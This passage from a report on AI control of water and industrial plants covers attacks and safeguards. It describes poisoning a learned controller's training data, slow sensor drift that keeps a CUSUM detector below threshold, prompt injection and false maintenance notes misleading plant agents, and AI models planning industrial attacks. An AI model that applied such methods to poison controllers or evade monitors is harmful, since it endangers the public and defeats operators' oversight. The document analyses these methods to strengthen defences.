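Digge and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor with four measured quantities, two inputs and a record of 15 steps. With *δ* = −2, the design software reported success, but the reactor's deviations grew exponentially. The attack still worked when they added random noise of up to 0.05 to the measurements.

The proof relies on several conditions that a working plant may not meet:

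- The plant behaves linearly and doesn't change over time.
- Sensors measure every quantity needed to describe its condition.
- The intruder can read the recorded inputs and responses and rewrite the responses.
- The engineers use a linear rule that stabilises the plant in the record.

The false record can also be detected, even though it is mathematically consistent. In the simulation, its values grew far larger than the true ones after a few steps. In the tank example, the reading falls below zero at hour 8, which is impossible for a concentration. Checking the readings against physical limits would catch that, and so would comparing the training file with an untouched copy of the sensor data. Digge and colleagues suggest that an intruder who targeted only the patterns closest to instability might need smaller changes, but they leave this to future work.

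Testing the controller before giving it full control could also expose the problem. The trial at JSR's chemical plant compared the AI system's instructions with the judgement of experienced operators before the system moved any valves. A controller that added chlorine to overdosed water would probably have failed such a test. A poisoned model that misbehaved only in rare conditions would be harder to find. The attack on the reactor makes the plant unstable from the start, not just in rare conditions.

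An interlock is well suited to stopping a poisoned controller because the live readings are still true. In the dosing plant, a high-chlorine trip would work even if it used the same probe as the controller, as long as the probe was accurate and the intruder had not changed the trip's settings. A utility that also worries about falsified live readings still needs a separate sensor.

### Detecting an attack without a model of the plant

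In a man-in-the-middle attack, an intruder sits between the plant and its controller. The intruder sends the controller fake readings that look normal while sending harmful commands to the plant. A controller with a good model of the plant can predict the next reading and compare it with the one that arrives. A model-free reinforcement learning controller learns how valuable its actions are without building such a model.

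Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use those learned values as a substitute. If the values are correct, then on average

value of an action now = immediate reward + *γ* × value of the next state

Here *γ* is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight future outcomes get. Each time the controller takes a given action in a given state, the detector records the difference between the two sides of the equation, and it averages these differences. Fabricated readings shift the average if the intruder does not know exactly how the plant behaves.

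The controller's own values contain errors too. If none is larger than *ε*, the average can reach (1 + *γ*)*ε* without any attack, so that is where the alarm threshold goes. Let *Φ* be the smallest shift that the intruder's imperfect imitation causes in any of the averages. Errors in the learned values can hide up to (1 + *γ*)*ε* of it. The detector can therefore guarantee to catch the attack without false alarms only if

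*Φ* > 2(1 + *γ*)*ε*

Rani and Franceschetti call this the information advantage condition. With *γ* = 0.4 and *ε* = 0.1, the alarm threshold is 0.14 and the imitation must cause a shift of more than 0.28. If the intruder attacks only a tenth of the time, the average moves a tenth as far, and the required shift rises to 2.8. The guarantee also applies only after the controller has repeated its actions many times, and a tank could overflow before then.

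They also prove that, with any detector, the training the controller needs grows at least in proportion to the time the intruder has spent watching the plant. Their detector achieves this minimum rate, so an intruder who watches for twice as long forces the controller to train for about twice as long. Finding intruders early therefore reduces the training needed as well as limiting what they can steal.

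The rate leaves out a factor that may be very large in practice. According to Rani and Franceschetti, training time also grows with (1 + *γ*)² ÷ (1 − *γ*)³. Their simulation, a random walk among 11 positions, used *γ* = 0.4. The voltage controller in Chung and Zhang used 0.995 because it had to consider consequences many hours ahead. Under the formula, raising *γ* from 0.4 to 0.995 multiplies the training time by about 3.5 million. This scaling is rough, but it suggests that success on the small problem is weak evidence of success on a grid.

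Real plants also change after training. A worn pump or a new pipe would shift the averages without any attack, and Rani and Franceschetti list this kind of drift as future work. But a utility doesn't have to rely on learned values alone. It can get a partial model simply by calculating how much chlorine the pump has added and how much water has flowed. Separately wired instruments would give it readings that the intruder may not control.

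### Three copies that share one input

Copying a learned controller protects only the parts that the designers copy. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) disturbed the power supply or clock signal of a small chip while it ran a learning controller (*Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*). The simplest version of this controller keeps its Q-values in a table and updates them as it gains experience. In a simulated traffic-light controller, one infinite value in the table increased the vehicles' accumulated waiting time from about 133 to 19,500 seconds, and the controller did not recover during the remaining training.

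A protected version kept three copies of the table and took a majority vote. Of 200 attempts to corrupt an update in the traffic controller, 72 produced a detected fault, and the vote corrected all of them. The other 128 stopped the chip. In a water plant, stopping the controller might be safer than letting it run on a corrupted table, but only if the pump then goes to a safe state instead of continuing at its last speed.

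The vote can't correct an error that reaches all three copies. The controller reads each reward once and uses it to update every copy, so a false reward makes all three wrong in the same way. The voting program also runs only once. Slooff and colleagues inferred these limits from the design and did not test an intruder who corrupts several copies at once, but the same reasoning applies to a safety trip that relies on the same probe as the controller.

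Most waterworks are less exposed to this attack because it requires physical access to the chip. The researchers also had the chip signal when to attack, which an ordinary controller wouldn't do. A false sensor reading is an easier way to create a shared error, because a plant controller that learns while it runs would usually calculate its rewards from sensor data.

A learned controller can learn the wrong behavior from false readings. Suppose a chlorine probe reads 0.3 mg/L low for a month. The controller is rewarded when the probe shows the target, so it learns to overdose. After staff repair the probe, a conventional loop soon returns to the right dose, but the learned controller may keep overdosing until new experience replaces the old. How long that takes depends on the learning rate. If each update keeps 30% of the old value, as in one experiment in Slooff and colleagues, less than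 3% of a single error remains after three updates. If each update keeps 90%, about 35% remains after ten. Values that the controller rarely updates could stay wrong for much longer.

A plant can avoid this by freezing the model during operation and retraining it only on checked data. The model would then adapt more slowly, and someone would have to check the data.

### Agents that read logs and alarms

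Large language models can read maintenance notes, alarm messages and manuals as well as numbers. If a plant builds one into an agent, a system that can take actions through other software, false text can mislead it even when every sensor is correct. An attacker might put an instruction in the text, which is called prompt injection. This works because the model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

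A false note can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. Suppose the chlorine probe correctly shows 3 mg/L, but the maintenance log contains a false entry that a technician is calibrating the probe and its high readings are meaningless. An agent that trusts the entry might leave the pump running. A human operator could make the same mistake, but might phone the technician. False text can also make a false number more believable. For example, a note about muddy water after a storm could make an unusually high chlorine dose seem reasonable.

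Text is harder to check than numbers. A PLC can reject a set point outside 0.4 to 1.0 mg/L, but no similar range separates true maintenance notes from false ones. More people, including contractors, may also be able to write to a log than to change a sensor signal. A plant could require a second source before the agent acts on a note, or keep free text away from any agent that can issue commands.

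None of the attack experiments above tested a language model. The industrial uses described earlier, at K-water and California's grid operator, do not give such models direct control. There seems to be no public trial in which testers planted false text in a working plant's logs and measured how often an agent changed its commands. Results from office assistants wouldn't show how often this would happen, because a plant agent reads different documents and has different permissions. A utility could measure it by mixing false notes with real ones in a simulated copy of its own plant before connecting the agent to a pump.

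## What do past accidents and attacks show?

No AI system controlled the equipment in any of the accidents below, and investigators have not reported one doing so in any of the attacks. AI appears only in the latest cases, where attackers used it to write software. The older cases are still useful because a pump responds to a command the same way whatever issued it. They show what happens in a plant when a reading is false and the backup doesn't work, but not how often a learned controller would give a bad command or whether it would spot a false reading that a fixed program missed.

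Published cases also make backups look less reliable than they are, because when an interlock works, the plant stops, staff restart it, and usually nobody outside hears about it.

### The Taum Sauk reservoir

The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri stores energy by pumping water to a mountaintop reservoir and letting it run back down through turbines when demand is high. In 2005, the upper reservoir had no spillway to carry away excess water, so its safety depended on the pumps stopping in time.

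The owner, AmerenUE, had lined the reservoir in 2004 and installed new level sensors. The sensors measured water pressure from inside long pipes fastened to the reservoir's sloping inner wall. The fastenings came loose and the pipes bent, which made the sensors read too low. In late September 2005, staff saw water coming over the wall. They found the bent pipes soon afterwards, set the pumps to stop at a level about two feet lower as a safety margin, and put off the repair.

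By 14 December, the error was larger than the margin. The pumps kept running while the sensors showed a safe level. Water spilled over the wall and washed out the rockfill beneath it, and part of the embankment collapsed shortly after 5 a.m.

The reservoir had two backup probes of a different type, which detect water by its electrical conductivity and should have stopped the pumps. An independent panel of consultants reported to FERC in 2006 that these probes were higher than the lowest part of the wall, which had settled unevenly since the 1960s. Water could spill over there without reaching the probes. Engineers had also reprogrammed the automatic shutdown so that the pumps would stop only if both probes were wet.

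More than a billion gallons of water ran down the mountain in about half an hour. The flood destroyed a park superintendent's house and swept away the family of five, who all survived. It also hit a state park campground, which was empty because it was winter. AmerenUE agreed to a $15 million settlement with FERC, and the plant didn't reopen until 2010. The rebuilt reservoir has a spillway, which releases excess water even if the sensor readings are wrong.

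### The Buncefield fuel depot

Three days before the Taum Sauk collapse, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot, north of London. British regulators describe the sequence in *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011):

- At about 7 p.m. on 10 December, a pipeline began filling the tank, at roughly 550 cubic metres an hour.
- At about 3 a.m., the level gauge stuck at around two-thirds full, while the petrol kept rising.
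- At 5.37 a.m., petrol began to spill from the top of the tank and form a cloud of vapour.
- At 6.01 a.m., the cloud exploded.

All the gauge's high-level alarms used its reading, so none of them sounded. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it was not working. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the operating position. The installers had not fitted the padlock because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering.

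More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped. The explosion injured 43 people, and the fire spread to more than 20 tanks and burned for several days. Nobody died, largely because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring offices were almost empty. The official investigation put the total cost at around £1 billion.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 times a year. Analysts usually assume 0.1 faults a year in a control loop, so this rate was about 500 times higher. Most of the faults could not have caused an overflow, because the tank also had to be filling towards the top at the time. But a hazard study that used the usual figure would have badly underestimated how often the switch would be needed.

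Buncefield and Taum Sauk each had a backup with its own sensor of a different type, an arrangement that reliability calculations favour. Both backups failed for reasons that the usual formula for probability of failure on demand leaves out, because it covers only random faults that arise between tests. The Buncefield switch may have been useless from the day it was installed in July 2004. The Taum Sauk probes could have passed a test in a bucket of water, and only a survey comparing their height with the lowest part of the wall would have exposed the problem.

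At Buncefield, about 1,400 cubic metres of petrol entered the tank between 3 a.m. and the overflow, but the gauge reading did not change. An AI controller with the same reading would probably have kept filling too, unless it also compared the level with the volume going in. The mismatch was large enough for a simple program to catch, but according to the regulators, the depot's supervisors had little information about the flow in the pipeline filling the tank.

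### Software in place of hardware interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated patients with an electron beam or X-rays. To make X-rays, it used a beam about a hundred times stronger and put a metal target in its path. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to stop the strong beam from firing when the machine was in the wrong position. The designers of the Therac-25 left these out and relied on software checks.

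Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) trace two of the overdoses to a timing error in the software. If an operator corrected a treatment entry quickly, the software could leave some parts of the machine set for the old treatment and others for the new one. The Therac-20's software contained the same error, but that machine's hardware blew fuses and nobody received an overdose.

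False readings made the harm worse. In one accident in Texas, the beam overwhelmed the dose detectors, so the machine displayed a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator told it to continue, and the patient received a second overdose.

The manufacturer's safety analysis had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for that figure. It implies far more reliability than IEC 61511 now lets a plant claim for an ordinary control system, which can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most. The manufacturer eventually added hardware safeguards, including an independent shutdown circuit.

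The Therac-25's software was a small fixed program, yet no one noticed its worst error until operators typed fast enough to trigger it. A learned controller is harder to inspect, so the case for keeping hardware interlocks is at least as strong in AI-controlled systems.

### Attacks before 2026

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the clearest case of sensor data being falsified while a plant was running. The malware changed the speed of uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant and replayed recordings of normal readings to the monitoring system, so the process looked fine to operators while the centrifuges broke. The security analyst Ralph Langner argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the attackers could have done much more damage at once but held back to stay hidden, which would make their restraint the main limit on the harm.

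In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. They could open the breakers themselves, so they did not need false readings. Joe Weiss, the security consultant who described the faulty Florida voltage sensor, writes in Control Global's *Water utilities make water, not packets* that the attackers also overwrote the software in devices that carried signals between the control system and the substations. This made recovery harder. Crews limited the outage by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

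The Triton malware, found in 2017, targeted the safety instrumented system at a Saudi petrochemical plant. There is no public evidence that the attackers falsified process readings. The safety controllers detected a fault that the malware had caused and shut the plant down, which exposed the intrusion. Investigators found that staff had left a key switch on the controllers in the position that allowed reprogramming, so an intruder on the plant's network could change the safety system's program even though the system was separate.

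The February 2021 incident in Oldsmar, Florida, may not have been an attack. An operator saw the set point for sodium hydroxide, which makes water less acidic, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million and immediately changed it back. Local officials blamed a remote intruder. The FBI said in 2023 that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion, and Weiss notes in Control Global's *Not solving the right problem* that later reviews pointed to human error. The change was to a command, and the sensor readings stayed accurate. The operator limited the harm by watching the screen, a check that a utility may lose when it hands dosing to an AI system.

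### The 2026 attacks on water utilities

In late July 2026, attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026). Residents did not have to change how they used their water. Michigan then reported attacks on nine systems, and an official said all nine were operating safely, according to AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

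The best official account is FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), which covers incidents in at least seven states. The attackers reached the controllers over the internet, changed the controllers' network addresses and set new passwords. Operators could no longer monitor or control some equipment, and some sites lost pressure or flooded. CISA (2026) adds that the attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

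These were mostly cases of missing data, which operators notice sooner than false data. At least one organisation also found altered programs on its PLCs. According to the FBI and EPA, the severity of the effects depended partly on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Their notice recommends practising manual operation, which gets harder if an AI system runs the plant every day.

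Attackers targeted more than 100 exposed US water systems in July, according to a CISA count reported in *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026). Kann and Yamanouchi (2026) describe breaches at two Georgia systems in *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* One of the two systems, in Clayton County, had a service disruption that officials are investigating as a possible attack. Weiss points out that the disruption first looked like an ordinary pump-station failure.

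Responsibility for the Minnesota attacks is less clear. Investigators considered whether Iran was responsible (CBS News, *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*, 2026). An industry memo also mentioned Iran, but DiMolfetta found no direct evidence in it that Iran was involved (*CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, 2026). CyberScoop later wrote that the US government had blamed Iran for a recent campaign against water systems, but did not specify which campaign.

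An earlier campaign came closer to combining false data with missing interlocks. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026), last updated five days before the first Minnesota reports, describes attacks on water, energy and local government sites since at least March. The attackers altered the data on operators' displays. They also changed PLC programs in ways that disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning. At one site, the altered program kept the normal control functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits.

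The shutdown logic in these cases ran on the PLCs that the attackers had reached. They could not have reached a hardwired trip with its own sensor. The agencies mention disruption and financial loss at some sites but do not name the sites or report injuries, so it is unclear how close any site came to a serious accident.

### A private count of water incidents

News reports favour attacks. For accidents as well, the main count comes from Weiss, whose company keeps a database of what it calls control system cyber incidents. In Control Global, Weiss gives these figures for water and wastewater from 1994 to 2026:

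- There were more than 250 incidents worldwide.
- More than 35% involved problems with process sensors.
- About 25% involved malicious activity.
- More than 20 incidents led to boil-water notices.
- The incidents injured more than 150 members of the public.

Weiss writes that in many of the cases, the PLCs worked as designed and incorrect measurements caused the damage. This fits the behaviour of the chlorine loop with a dirty probe and suggests that sensor faults deserve at least as much attention as intruders.

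The database is private, so outsiders can't check the entries or recalculate the percentages. Weiss counts any event in which electronic process data became wrong, late or unavailable, whatever the cause. That is much broader than the usual meaning of "cyber incident". The categories may overlap, since an attacker could falsify sensor readings. The 250 incidents in 33 years average fewer than eight a year worldwide. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems, so the database surely misses most sensor faults and can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

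The percentages also depend on how Weiss counts a campaign. About 63 of the 250 incidents, a quarter, were malicious. If the July 2026 attacks added 100 incidents, the malicious share would rise to 163 out of 350, or 47%, and the share with sensor problems would fall from 35% to about 25%. If the whole campaign counted as one incident, neither share would noticeably change. Weiss doesn't say which method the database uses.

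### Sensors or networks first?

Weiss argues in Control Global that the water industry wrongly focuses on protecting networks rather than sensors. Many process sensors cannot prove that a reading is genuine, and common computer-security measures don't work on them. A secure network will still carry a wrong value to the operator's screen without any sign of trouble. Weiss calls for an independent check on the physical process, so that staff can tell when the sensor, the PLC and the display all have the same wrong value.

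In *The Utility No One Is Watching*, Andrew Huff, an epidemiologist and security engineer, blames the July attacks on controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, often without a password. He cites a 30 July scan by the security company Censys, which found 4,148 exposed devices from the maker of the PLCs in the FBI notice. About 71% were in the United States, and 59% of all the exposed devices were on mobile phone networks. Many are probably at remote wells and pumping stations, where a contractor installed a modem that the utility never recorded.

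The 2026 evidence supports what Huff says about how attackers get in. No public account of these attacks describes tampering with a sensor. The false data appeared on displays after the attackers had already reached a controller, so better sensors would not have kept them out.

But taking every controller off the internet would not have prevented Taum Sauk, Buncefield, or the incidents involving sensors, which make up more than a third of Weiss's total. Weiss runs a consultancy in this field, so he has an interest in the argument, as do the network-security vendors on the other side.

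A utility should disconnect exposed PLCs first, because this takes little work and protects against the attacks now under way. Adding a separate sensor that can stop the equipment takes more work, but it protects against dirt and miscalibration as well as intruders. The separate sensor matters more where an AI system acts on the readings without a person's approval.

An independent measurement that only feeds another display still relies on someone to notice it and act, which Weiss's wording can obscure. At Taum Sauk, staff knew for more than two months before the collapse that the main sensors were wrong.

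### Poisoned water or failed treatment?

Huff argues that attacks on chemical dosing, which attract the most alarm, cannot plausibly cause mass casualties where the utility properly monitors its finished water. Huff's confidence in this judgement is 95 out of 100. The limits are mostly physical, because the pump has a maximum output, the tank holds a limited stock of chemical, and the water takes time to reach customers and mixes with other water on the way. Many chemicals would also make the water undrinkable before it became dangerous.

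The new set point at Oldsmar would have produced roughly a 1% sodium hydroxide solution, if the equipment could have delivered it. Such water would burn the mouth on contact. Huff cites an Idaho National Laboratory study that estimated the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the public, with acidity monitors along the way.

Huff thinks loss of pressure or treatment is the more likely danger. When pressure in the pipes falls, groundwater and sewage can enter through leaks. The four accidents Huff compares differ greatly in scale.

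| Accident | What went wrong | People made ill | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, 1993 | Filters let a chlorine-resistant parasite through | About 403,000 | 69 |
| Walkerton, Ontario, 2000 | Chlorination and monitoring failed after heavy rain | More than 2,000 | 7 |
| Hooper Bay, Alaska, 1992 | Fluoride reached 150 parts per million instead of 1.2 | More than 260 | 1 |
| Portage, Michigan | Fluoride reached 92 mg/L near a school | 7 children | None reported |

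These are a few selected accidents, and the number of people harmed differs partly because the places differ in size. Milwaukee is a large city, while Hooper Bay is a village, where an overdose can harm a large share of the people but only a small number. Even so, the biggest disasters came from failing to remove or kill microbes, and Huff's ranking seems right for large systems.

The claim is weaker for small water systems. At Hooper Bay, fluoride rose to 125 times its target, compared with 111 times for the Oldsmar set point. Neither the pump's capacity nor the taste of the water prevented this, and there was no continuous monitor between the pump and the taps. Huff presents the case as the counterexample to the claim and mentions one other exception without describing it.

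Monitoring is the least secure of the limits because it depends on readings. The attackers who altered displays and disabled alarms earlier in 2026 were targeting monitoring. Pump capacity, tank size and dilution would still apply if monitoring failed, but they vary so much between plants that each utility has to calculate them for itself.

People can falsify readings too, as they did in Walkerton. Ontario's public inquiry found that the town's operators had recorded false chlorine measurements for years, and concluded that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors would have prevented the outbreak. A model trained on those logs would have learned from made-up chlorine levels. The operators did not intend to harm anyone, so a search for intruders would not have found the problem.

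False readings can also stop treatment directly. If a probe in the dosing plant sticks at a high value, the controller stops the chlorine pump. An overfeed interlock would not help, because it works by stopping the same pump. New Hampshire requires two safeguards against overfeeding, which on this evidence is less deadly in a large town than a loss of treatment.

A trip that shuts off the water when chlorine is too low would cover the gap. But a long shutdown would drain the storage tanks and lower the pressure, creating the other hazard that Huff describes. The utility would need enough stored water to supply customers while staff restored the chlorine. Otherwise, it might have to keep pumping and tell customers to boil their water.

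The 2026 attacks have done only modest harm so far. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that officials found no evidence of unsafe drinking water. Huff attributes the limited harm to crews who could run their plants by hand, though with only moderate confidence. Illness from a loss of pressure can take days to appear and may look like an ordinary stomach bug, so early reports could miss some cases.

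### What AI changes for attackers

In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were using AI to write tools against a common family of industrial controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes scripts that pose as legitimate monitoring software and can read and change a controller's memory. The agencies think the attackers are mainly studying targets and preparing for later disruption. They conclude that AI has greatly reduced the skill and time needed to develop such tools.

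The targeted models include versions built for safety functions, which is a particular concern for plants that run control and safety on shared hardware.

AI did not create the weaknesses. Siemens says the advisory describes no new vulnerabilities and attackers are exploiting badly configured devices, according to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*. Experts interviewed in Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) also think AI speeds up familiar methods. There is no public evidence that AI tools caused the July outages. The FBI and EPA notice names a different manufacturer's PLCs and doesn't mention AI.

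The security company Frenos, which sells protection against attacks on industrial systems, tested whether AI models could plan such attacks. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan complete attacks. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered advanced succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%, and the best foreign model with freely downloadable weights succeeded in 36.2%. The test covered only planning, so it doesn't show how many of the plans would have worked against a real plant with staff and interlocks.

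Better planning weakens Huff's argument that an outsider can't know the limits of a particular plant. The attackers in the Iranian-affiliated campaign copied program files from PLCs before altering them. Such files can reveal set points, alarm limits and the order in which equipment starts. Interpreting them takes training, but AI could make the work much faster. The files would be less helpful for facts the program doesn't contain, such as the size of a relief valve or the wiring of a separate trip.

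AI probably also raises the number of attacks each year by letting less skilled groups take part. If attacks became ten times as frequent, a utility would have to cut each attack's chance of success to a tenth to keep its risk the same. Disconnecting its PLCs from the internet might achieve that against attackers who scan for easy targets, but not against an attacker already inside the network.

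## Can software checks replace a separate interlock?

A software check usually costs a utility less than a separate interlock with a new sensor, cable and switch. The software might look for suspicious readings, compare several sensors, or overrule the AI system when a command seems dangerous. These checks can catch many of the AI system's mistakes. But if a check uses the same readings as the AI system, one false reading can cause both to fail.

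A water tank is enough to test each kind of check. It has a floor area of 100 square metres and a wall 3.2 metres high. A pump fills it, customers draw water from it, and the controller should keep the level at or below 3.0 metres. Suppose the level sensor reads 0.4 metres low.

### Comparing readings with a prediction

An anomaly detector predicts what a sensor should show and raises an alarm when the reading is too far off. The difference is a residual, as in state estimation. For the tank, the prediction needs only the last reading and the two flows:

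predicted level = last reading + (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ area

Flow meters and level sensors are never exact, so small residuals are normal. Suppose the detector runs once a minute and raises an alarm when the residual reaches 20 millimetres. An intruder who knows this could shift the reading by slightly less than 20 millimetres a minute, and the error would reach 0.4 metres in a little over 20 minutes without triggering an alarm.

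A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, makes this harder by keeping a running total:

new sum = old sum + size of the residual − allowance

The allowance covers ordinary noise, and the sum never goes below zero. With an allowance of 1 millimetre a minute and an alarm above 20 millimetres, an informed intruder can add 20 millimetres of error and then only 1 millimetre a minute without triggering the alarm. Building up an error of 0.4 metres now takes 380 minutes, more than six hours. That gives staff time to measure the level some other way, but the detector does not limit the error's eventual size.

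A smaller allowance would slow the intruder further but cause more false alarms. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) shows how to set the CUSUM threshold for a chosen rate of false alarms. It also analyses "zero-alarm attacks", which stay below the threshold. An intruder who can also falsify the flow readings has even more freedom, because they can make the predicted level follow the false one.

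### Results from a small treatment plant

Much of the evidence on these detectors comes from the Secure Water Treatment testbed, or SWaT. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes it as a scaled-down but fully working purification plant that has six stages and produces about five gallons of water a minute. Researchers can download recordings of its normal operation and of staged attacks.

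In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on SWaT and two other industrial testbeds. They set each alarm threshold to flag 1% of the normal readings in the training data. On later SWaT recordings, four of the five detectors flagged about 80% of the normal readings. Normal behaviour had shifted between the two periods, although the data don't show why.

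They then tried two remedies. One lets the alarm threshold follow recent data, and the other regularly updates the detector's statistics on normal behaviour. The table gives the results for two neural-network detectors, NSIBF and GDN.

| Detector | Remedy | Attack readings flagged | Normal readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSIBF | Moving threshold | 71.1% | 3.3% |
| NSIBF | Updated statistics | 40.2% | 4.7% |
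| GDN | Moving threshold | 16.4% | 10.4% |
| GDN | Updated statistics | 35.1% | 1.3% |

Even the false-alarm rate in the first row, 3.3%, would be hard for a plant to tolerate, because it means about 48 minutes of false alarms a day. If a plant were under attack for one day a year, the detector would be in alarm for about 17 hours during the attack and about 288 hours when there was no attack. A utility could not let such an alarm stop the pumps automatically, and operators might start to ignore it.

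Updating can also teach a detector that an attack is normal. One attack in the SWaT recordings lasts ten hours. The fifth detector, GeCo, had kept its false alarms to 1.3% without any remedy. Shi and colleagues measured how often it scored a random attack reading as more suspicious than a random normal one. It did so 89% of the time before they updated its statistics and 52% afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing.

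GeCo builds process models that engineers can read, and according to *GeCos Replacing Experts*, it performs as well as rules written by experts. But it led on SWaT and not on WADI, a water distribution testbed, where it scored only 68%. A buyer may not be able to tell which product suits a given plant. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports that a team in Aachen compared ways of preparing sensor data for such detectors. The most accurate method did not catch the most attacks, and plant operators have no way to know which measure a vendor optimised for.

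Some detectors check physical behaviour that is harder to fake than a water-level reading. *Time Constant* (2024) measures how long pumps and valves take to change state and applies a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test to those times. In live tests on the SWaT water-treatment testbed, the method detected at least 80% of attacks of four types but did less well on the other types.

### Two out of three

A plant with three sensors can require two of them to agree before it acts. If each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to show a dangerous level, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 × 0.01² = 0.0003. This also prevents needless shutdowns, because one sensor stuck at a high value can't stop the pump on its own.

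Voting does not prevent failures that affect all three sensors at once. If 5% of the failures are of this kind, as assumed for the chlorine probes, they add 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 and raise the total to about 0.0008.

If a technician calibrates all three level sensors against a gauge board mounted 0.4 metres out of place, all three will read 0.4 metres low. Because they agree, a vote among them will make the false level look more trustworthy. At Taum Sauk, a vote among the level sensors in the bent pipes would probably also have given a falsely low level.

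A shared network has the same effect if an intruder can alter all three signals at one point. Power grids have many such points, because devices called concentrators combine readings from many instruments before sending them to the control centre. Haider and colleagues tested a defence that keeps changing the labels on grid readings. They assumed that an intruder could tamper with the links on either side of a concentrator, and their method still detected more than 92% of attacks by a simulated attacker that could observe the defence and adapt to it. They also assumed that the instruments give correct readings, so relabelling would not expose a set of badly calibrated ones.

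Copies of a program similarly share faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate computing remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. It adds that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces these faults. *GURU* (2026) describes software faults present in every identical copy as the main common-cause concern with digital controls in nuclear plants.

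A vote among the three sensors is much more reliable if they work on different principles and have separate wiring, but no vote can recover the true level once half or more of the sensors may be giving false readings.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture pairs an advanced, unproven controller with a simple one that has been proved safe. A decision module chooses which one runs the plant. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the architecture for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while they run. Researchers have since adapted it to deep learning and reinforcement learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report on AI and functional safety, also discusses this kind of supervision.

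*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the reserve controller only has to keep the plant safe. It can therefore be simpler than the advanced one. For the tank, it could be a few lines of code that start the pump at 2.0 metres and stop it at 2.8, regardless of electricity use.

This protects well against a faulty model. If poisoned training data had taught the AI system to keep pumping into a full tank, the decision module would hand control to the reserve controller in time, provided the level reading was correct.

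The decision module monitors the system's state and the proposed actions (*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, 2025), but it depends on sensors for the state, so a false reading can make it switch too late. Suppose it switches to the reserve controller when the level would pass 3.0 metres within ten minutes. The pump can raise the level by at most 0.4 metres an hour, or 0.07 metres in ten minutes, so the switch comes at a reading of 2.93 metres. If the sensor reads 0.4 metres low, the true level at that reading is 3.33 metres, which is above the 3.2-metre wall, so the tank overflows while the AI system is still in control. Switching earlier wouldn't help if the reserve controller used the same sensor, because it would stop filling at a reading of 2.8 metres, when the water was already at the top of the wall.

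The switching rule is hard to get right even when the readings are correct. Designers can calculate the switching conditions in advance so that the check runs quickly, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that the guarantee then depends on the quality of those calculations. If the conditions are cautious, the check takes control from the AI system more often than necessary.

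### A filter that changes the command

A safety filter adjusts the AI system's commands instead of replacing the controller. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive when the plant is safe and zero at the limit. In the tank, *h* is 3.0 metres minus the level. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

The constant *α* sets how quickly the plant may approach the limit. If *α* is 1 per hour, the condition for the tank becomes

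rate of rise (metres per hour) ≤ 3.0 − level

At each step, the filter picks the allowed command closest to the one the AI system requested. The AI system can run the pump at full speed until the level reaches 2.6 metres, where the filter limits the rise to 0.4 metres an hour. The limit falls to 0.2 metres an hour at 2.8 metres, and at 3.0 metres the pump may only replace the water that customers use. If the readings and the filter's model of the tank are right, the level can't pass 3.0 metres whatever the AI system requests.

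With the sensor reading 0.4 metres low, the filter uses the true level minus 0.4, so it enforces

rate of rise ≤ 3.4 − true level

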